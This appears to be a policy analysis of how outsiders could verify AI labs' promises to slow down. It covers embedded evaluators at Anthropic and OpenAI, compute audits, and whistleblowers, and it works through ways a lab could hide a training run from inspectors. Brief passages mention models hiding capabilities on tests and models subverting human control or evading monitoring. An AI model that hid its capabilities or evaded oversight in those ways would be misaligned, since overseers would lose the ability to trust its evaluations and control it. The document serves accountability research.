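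Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful standard for powers like these. A lab should name the person who can stop a system, give a date and a measurable number, and show that someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation. Otherwise, they argue, the power to stop is only a claim. They propose that labs eventually sign contracts giving an outsider the authority to stop a system. A lab would find such a contract much harder to revise than its own policy.

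**Reputation.** Breaking a promise hurts a lab's reputation only if people find out. Anthropic has made this more likely by promising to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to protect staff who report violations. It has also agreed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Even when a broken promise becomes public, the penalty can be small. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the 20% of compute it had pledged to alignment, and it received bad publicity but remained a leading lab.

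### Whether the promises serve the labs

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. In his view, Anthropic wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage over its competitors.

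A company will naturally recommend practices it has already adopted, since it presumably adopted some of them because it thought they were necessary. Anthropic has also written that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A better test is whether the company has to give anything up to keep a promise. The audits in the accord require it to give up fairly little, while Anthropic's training delay gives up part of its lead. A speed limit for the whole industry is harder to classify, because it would slow Anthropic down but might also keep it ahead.

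Karpf also doubts that voluntary monitoring can work, because bank supervisors depend on the government's power to impose large fines. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply, in effect, that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became law later. That history supports starting with voluntary promises, but suggests that they eventually need to be backed by law.

Safety pledges are often partly advertising. Labs compete for customers and recruits who care about safety, and a pledge is easy to publish. But advertising can also make a promise harder to break, because a lab that has attracted people by promising to be careful has more to lose from visible carelessness than one that never promised anything, provided the promise was specific enough for people to recognise a breach.

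## How outsiders could check that restraint is real

When a lab promises to hold back, outsiders have to trust that it kept its promise. They also have to believe that it would have acted differently without the promise, because a lab gives up nothing by skipping a training run it never planned.

One good piece of evidence, such as a copy of the model, can show that a lab trained it. To show that a lab didn't, an inspector has to account for every chip that could have done the work. Suppose a lab wants to complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in six weeks, and each Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 42 days of 86,400 seconds,

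chips needed = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 42 × 86,400) ≈ 69,000

The run would use only about 3.4% of the chips at a lab with the equivalent of two million H100s, so an inspector who had accounted for 95% of them could still have missed it.

Outsiders also find it hard to verify what a lab would otherwise have done. The lab could give an evaluator its training and release schedule every quarter, before it decides on any delay. If it didn't want to share the schedule yet, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. The hash wouldn't reveal the schedule, but it would no longer match if anyone changed a date.

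A lab might write an unrealistic schedule so that it could later take credit for missing it. The evaluator could compare the schedule with the lab's chip bookings, staffing and prepared training data, which are much more expensive to fake.

METR may already be a suitable witness for Anthropic, because it had staff inside the company for more than six weeks before Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Those staff could probably find out whether a run was ready to start in November, though METR does not appear to have published anything about it.

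### What would expose cheating

A lab that has promised a limited release could supply the model to more companies than it admits, but if it had dozens of partners, as in Project Glasswing, someone would probably reveal it. Outsiders can't see whether the model was ready to launch or how the lab is using it internally.

A training run leaves job records, bills and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which staff and embedded evaluators can look for. However, a lab could still describe a new run as an experiment or as further training of an old model.

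To check a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR the dates when unreleased models became available to most employees. A small research team might have started earlier, so the evaluator would also need records of individual users.

**Omitted capabilities.** A model that does badly on a hacking test may lack the skill, refuse to use it, or hide it. An evaluator can retrain a copy to find out. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that retraining restores a capability the lab only suppressed much faster than it teaches one the model never learned. But the evaluator needs the lab's permission to retrain the weights, and can't tell from one model whether the lab has a more dangerous one.

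A lab can also be wrong about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and later disclosed it.

An auditor can compare a lab's list of excluded customers with its accounts and invoices, but may miss a buyer who uses a reseller or a false name. Restrictions on use are harder to check. Even Anthropic couldn't have confirmed that the military was keeping to the company's limits on the use of Claude Gov.

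Anyone can see what a lab has published. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, gives OpenAI a zero for disclosure of how it acquired the training data for two of its models. A score like this can't show whether a lab withheld information out of caution or for commercial reasons, or whether it shared its methods privately with a partner.

| Option | Evidence of cheating | Who could see it | What remains hidden |
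|---|---|---|---|
| Later or narrower release | Undisclosed customers | Customers, staff | Whether the model was ready, and its internal use |
| Later training | Job records, checkpoints, bills | Staff, evaluators, cloud providers | The original plan, and runs under another name |
| Later research use | Records of who used the model and when | Staff, evaluators | Informal use during training |
| Less capability research | Mismatches between job logs, chips and power | Auditors, staff | Capability work labelled as safety work |
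| Omitted capabilities | Skills that return after brief retraining | Evaluators with the weights | Stronger models elsewhere in the lab |
| Refused customers and uses | Accounts, invoices, usage records | Auditors, customers, staff | Resale, and uses the lab can't monitor |
| Less publication | Private sharing of methods | Staff, business partners | The lab's reasons for secrecy |

Several of these checks need someone inside the lab who doesn't work for it.

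### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six have company hardware, a place to work and access to internal tools, so they can watch training and safeguards in operation. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

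Six weeks earlier, METR had much less to work with when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

The new team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, normally, the architecture of Anthropic's models, though Anthropic may share architectural details that are especially relevant to a risk. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works with its rivals, so it has separated the team from the rest of METR. An evaluator can check a training delay without knowing the architecture, but might miss a new design that lets the lab make the same progress with less compute.

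METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and Anthropic has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR can tell readers how much access it had and whether it thought the redactions were justified, but readers may not learn what evidence is missing.

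Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. In the lowest of its three tiers, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish on the same terms as METR.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, which includes holding no shares in the company. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have supplied access and free tokens. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet.

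Gyges (2026) rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a lab that dislikes a voluntary evaluator's findings can decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

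METR's published work is some evidence against the worry about social ties, because it has criticised Anthropic repeatedly.

### What METR's reviews revealed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but other evidence persuaded it that the risk was very low.

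The August report is a better test of what deep access adds, because METR could compare the public text with a private version. The public text claimed that the speed-up was below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, though Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR also received data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump less convincing as an explanation. An outsider watching only product launches could therefore miss a lab speeding up, or mistake a delayed launch for a slowdown in research.

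METR's access was also limited. It worked from records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny put METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

Anthropic also supplied both the public wording and the private figures that undercut it. METR's finding that the company had described its own evidence too favourably is useful, but it doesn't show that METR would catch a lab that had falsified its records.

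The correction was also slow. METR published its review on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the report came out. If an evaluator took that long to check a six-week pause, the public would learn the result well after training had restarted. A permanent team should be faster because it can watch the pause as it happens.

Another review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the danger of models acting against their developers and found similar weaknesses in the August report. Its older terms let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic did neither. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Private examples convinced the reviewers that the company's monitoring was weaker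 than the public evidence suggested.

In all three reviews, METR found the public argument weaker than it looked but accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk. A sceptic might say METR has yet to deliver a verdict that would seriously hurt the company. It is also possible that the risk was low each time.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It consists of separate agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses how models work internally).

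| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
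| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Covers only that run at first |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The public can't see the unredacted report, but Transluce will give it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management.

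The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously limits outside checks on restraint. If OpenAI held back a model's release while using it for research, Transluce could report its findings about that model to the committee but not to the public.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

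Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used it to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

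In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

The four are examining how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards work, and none has the task of finding out whether the company is slowing down. METR might notice if the reinforcement learning run it is studying stopped, but it couldn't rule out another run elsewhere. By contrast, Amodei's September essay asked embedded evaluators to verify commitments, including those about pacing.

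### Auditing compute

An evaluator who wants to rule out a secret run needs a record of where the lab's computing time went. Larsen and Dean argue that almost any promise to slow down would benefit from one, because a lab could obey a restriction on most of its chips and break it on the rest. They propose "verified compute allocation disclosures", which would work as follows:

1. **Log the work.** The lab records every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time used and the account or person responsible. Research jobs also carry their code and datasets, and a link to any AI agent that started them. Customer jobs carry a note of whether the conversations feed into training.
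2. **Convert and classify.** The lab converts time on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, separates capability research from other work, and estimates how much hardware sat idle.
3. **Publish totals.** Perhaps every two weeks, the lab discloses how it divided its compute, its method, its conversion rates, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear.
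4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure against the underlying records.

The random sample is more powerful than it may look. In Larsen and Dean's example of a lab that has slowed down, other research uses 11% of compute. Suppose the lab hides capability work worth two percentage points there. If the 30 selections are independent, the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − 2/11)^30 ≈ 0.2%

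The sample would almost certainly include a disguised project, but the auditor would still have to recognise it. A description such as "improving the reliability of long coding tasks" could fit either safety or capability research, so the auditor needs to read the code and speak to the people who wrote it.

A lab could also keep some jobs out of the log, or move research to another company's computers. Larsen and Dean worry most about outside compute and misclassified work because both can happen without anyone planning to deceive. A manager might sincerely call a borderline project safety research, or buy training data that a supplier generated on its own chips. Larsen and Dean want labs to state explicitly that they are not doing these things, so that a false statement is easier to punish.

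Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no copy of their conversations, so the auditor can count the chips they use but can't see what they use them for. A research partner could pose as such a customer.

Larsen and Dean think their basic method wouldn't withstand a lab determined to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error around 6% even then. Nobody has tested that figure at a frontier lab.

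If the error means six percentage points of the lab's total compute, a lab that reports keeping to the 15% cap on capability research might be using 21%. Under the square-root formula from the section on compute, a lab that originally used 66% of its compute for this research would then work at about 56% of its original pace instead of 48%. The audit would still show that the lab had slowed down a lot.

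The same margin of error is too large for checking smaller promises. Safety research used only about 4% of Anthropic's total compute in July, so the audit might not detect a doubling of that share. The secret training run in the earlier example would also fall within the margin. An auditor would have to inspect the largest jobs individually, which should be easier because a run on 69,000 connected chips is hard to hide from the people who operate them.

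Larsen and Dean would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or a regulatory filing with serious penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves. It wouldn't eliminate lies by executives or a conspiracy they knew nothing about.

### Public measures, power and chips

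In September Anthropic proposed three public measures of the pace of AI development. Its own figures covered how it divided research compute and how much of its research Claude led. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic put the share of research done with full autonomy at zero, and that outside evaluators were expected to check the measurements. Until they do, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account.

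These measures would make a slowdown easier to notice if labs published them regularly and kept the definitions fixed. A single week's compute figures are weak evidence, because a lab can choose a quiet week or reschedule a large run. A fall in the share of research led by AI might only mean that the lab changed how it grades its agents.

Power and chip records are harder for a lab to manipulate than its own records, since other companies hold them. A data centre drawing a gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 H100s, so if its owner had logged only 500,000, an auditor would have reason to ask about the rest. Satellite photographs and planning documents give outsiders a rough idea of a site's size, but electricity suppliers and chip makers have much better figures.

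Outsiders can learn little from a lab's electricity use about what its chips are doing. Power use may hardly change when a lab moves chips from research to serving customers. A large pretraining run can make power demand swing as thousands of chips work in step, but operators use batteries and software to smooth these swings. Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify from power use, because the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers.

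Cloud companies can see which chips a lab rents and how heavily it uses them. Their contracts usually require them to keep this private, and some are also the lab's investors or competitors. It would probably be better for them to give their records to an auditor than to publish them.

### Employees who speak out

Hiding a large training run would require many employees to keep quiet. They would also know the original schedule, whether staff took the announcement seriously, and whether the "safety" project was really a product. Outsiders couldn't learn these things from the lab's electricity use. A lab that wants people to believe its claims of restraint should therefore protect employees who contradict them.

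Anthropic's promise to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees gives more people the information to recognise a false public statement. Showing them the training schedule and compute figures would also help.

OpenAI's programme makes it harder for employees to approach an evaluator. NPR reported that if someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who suspects management of breaking a promise is unlikely to report it under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but a whistleblower may not want assessors to ask OpenAI for them.

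SB 53 gives employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents some protection against retaliation if they report a substantial danger to public safety or a breach of the act to the authorities. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who schedules training jobs may not be in this group. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report illegal conduct, so their protection depends partly on whether a sham delay is illegal. It might be, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

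Employees at a publicly traded lab can report misleading statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards tips that lead to large penalties. But owning valuable shares can discourage them, because they may lose a lot of money if the company's reputation collapses, even if nobody retaliates. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company.

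### Which checks a lab can arrange alone

A lab can invite embedded evaluators today, let them publish freely and show them its schedules before it announces a delay. It can also log its compute, hire an auditor and release its staff from agreements that stop them from discussing broken promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done part of this. Signatories of the White House accord must hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors could examine compute records if the companies let them.

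Boards can also request outside reviews. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one for the August report.

Legislators would have to create any checks that a lab can't withdraw. They could give inspectors a permanent right of access, penalise false statements about compute, extend whistleblower protection to all technical staff and require cloud companies to hand over records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without them, two labs can both claim to host embedded evaluators while giving them very different access.

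A lab can prove that it has slowed down without its rivals' consent, but it needs their consent to show how much of its lead it has given up. This requires comparing data on unreleased models from several companies, measured in the same way. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle make this comparison. However, Anthropic's confidentiality rules currently keep METR's embedded team separate from METR's other work, so both companies would first have to agree to share the results.
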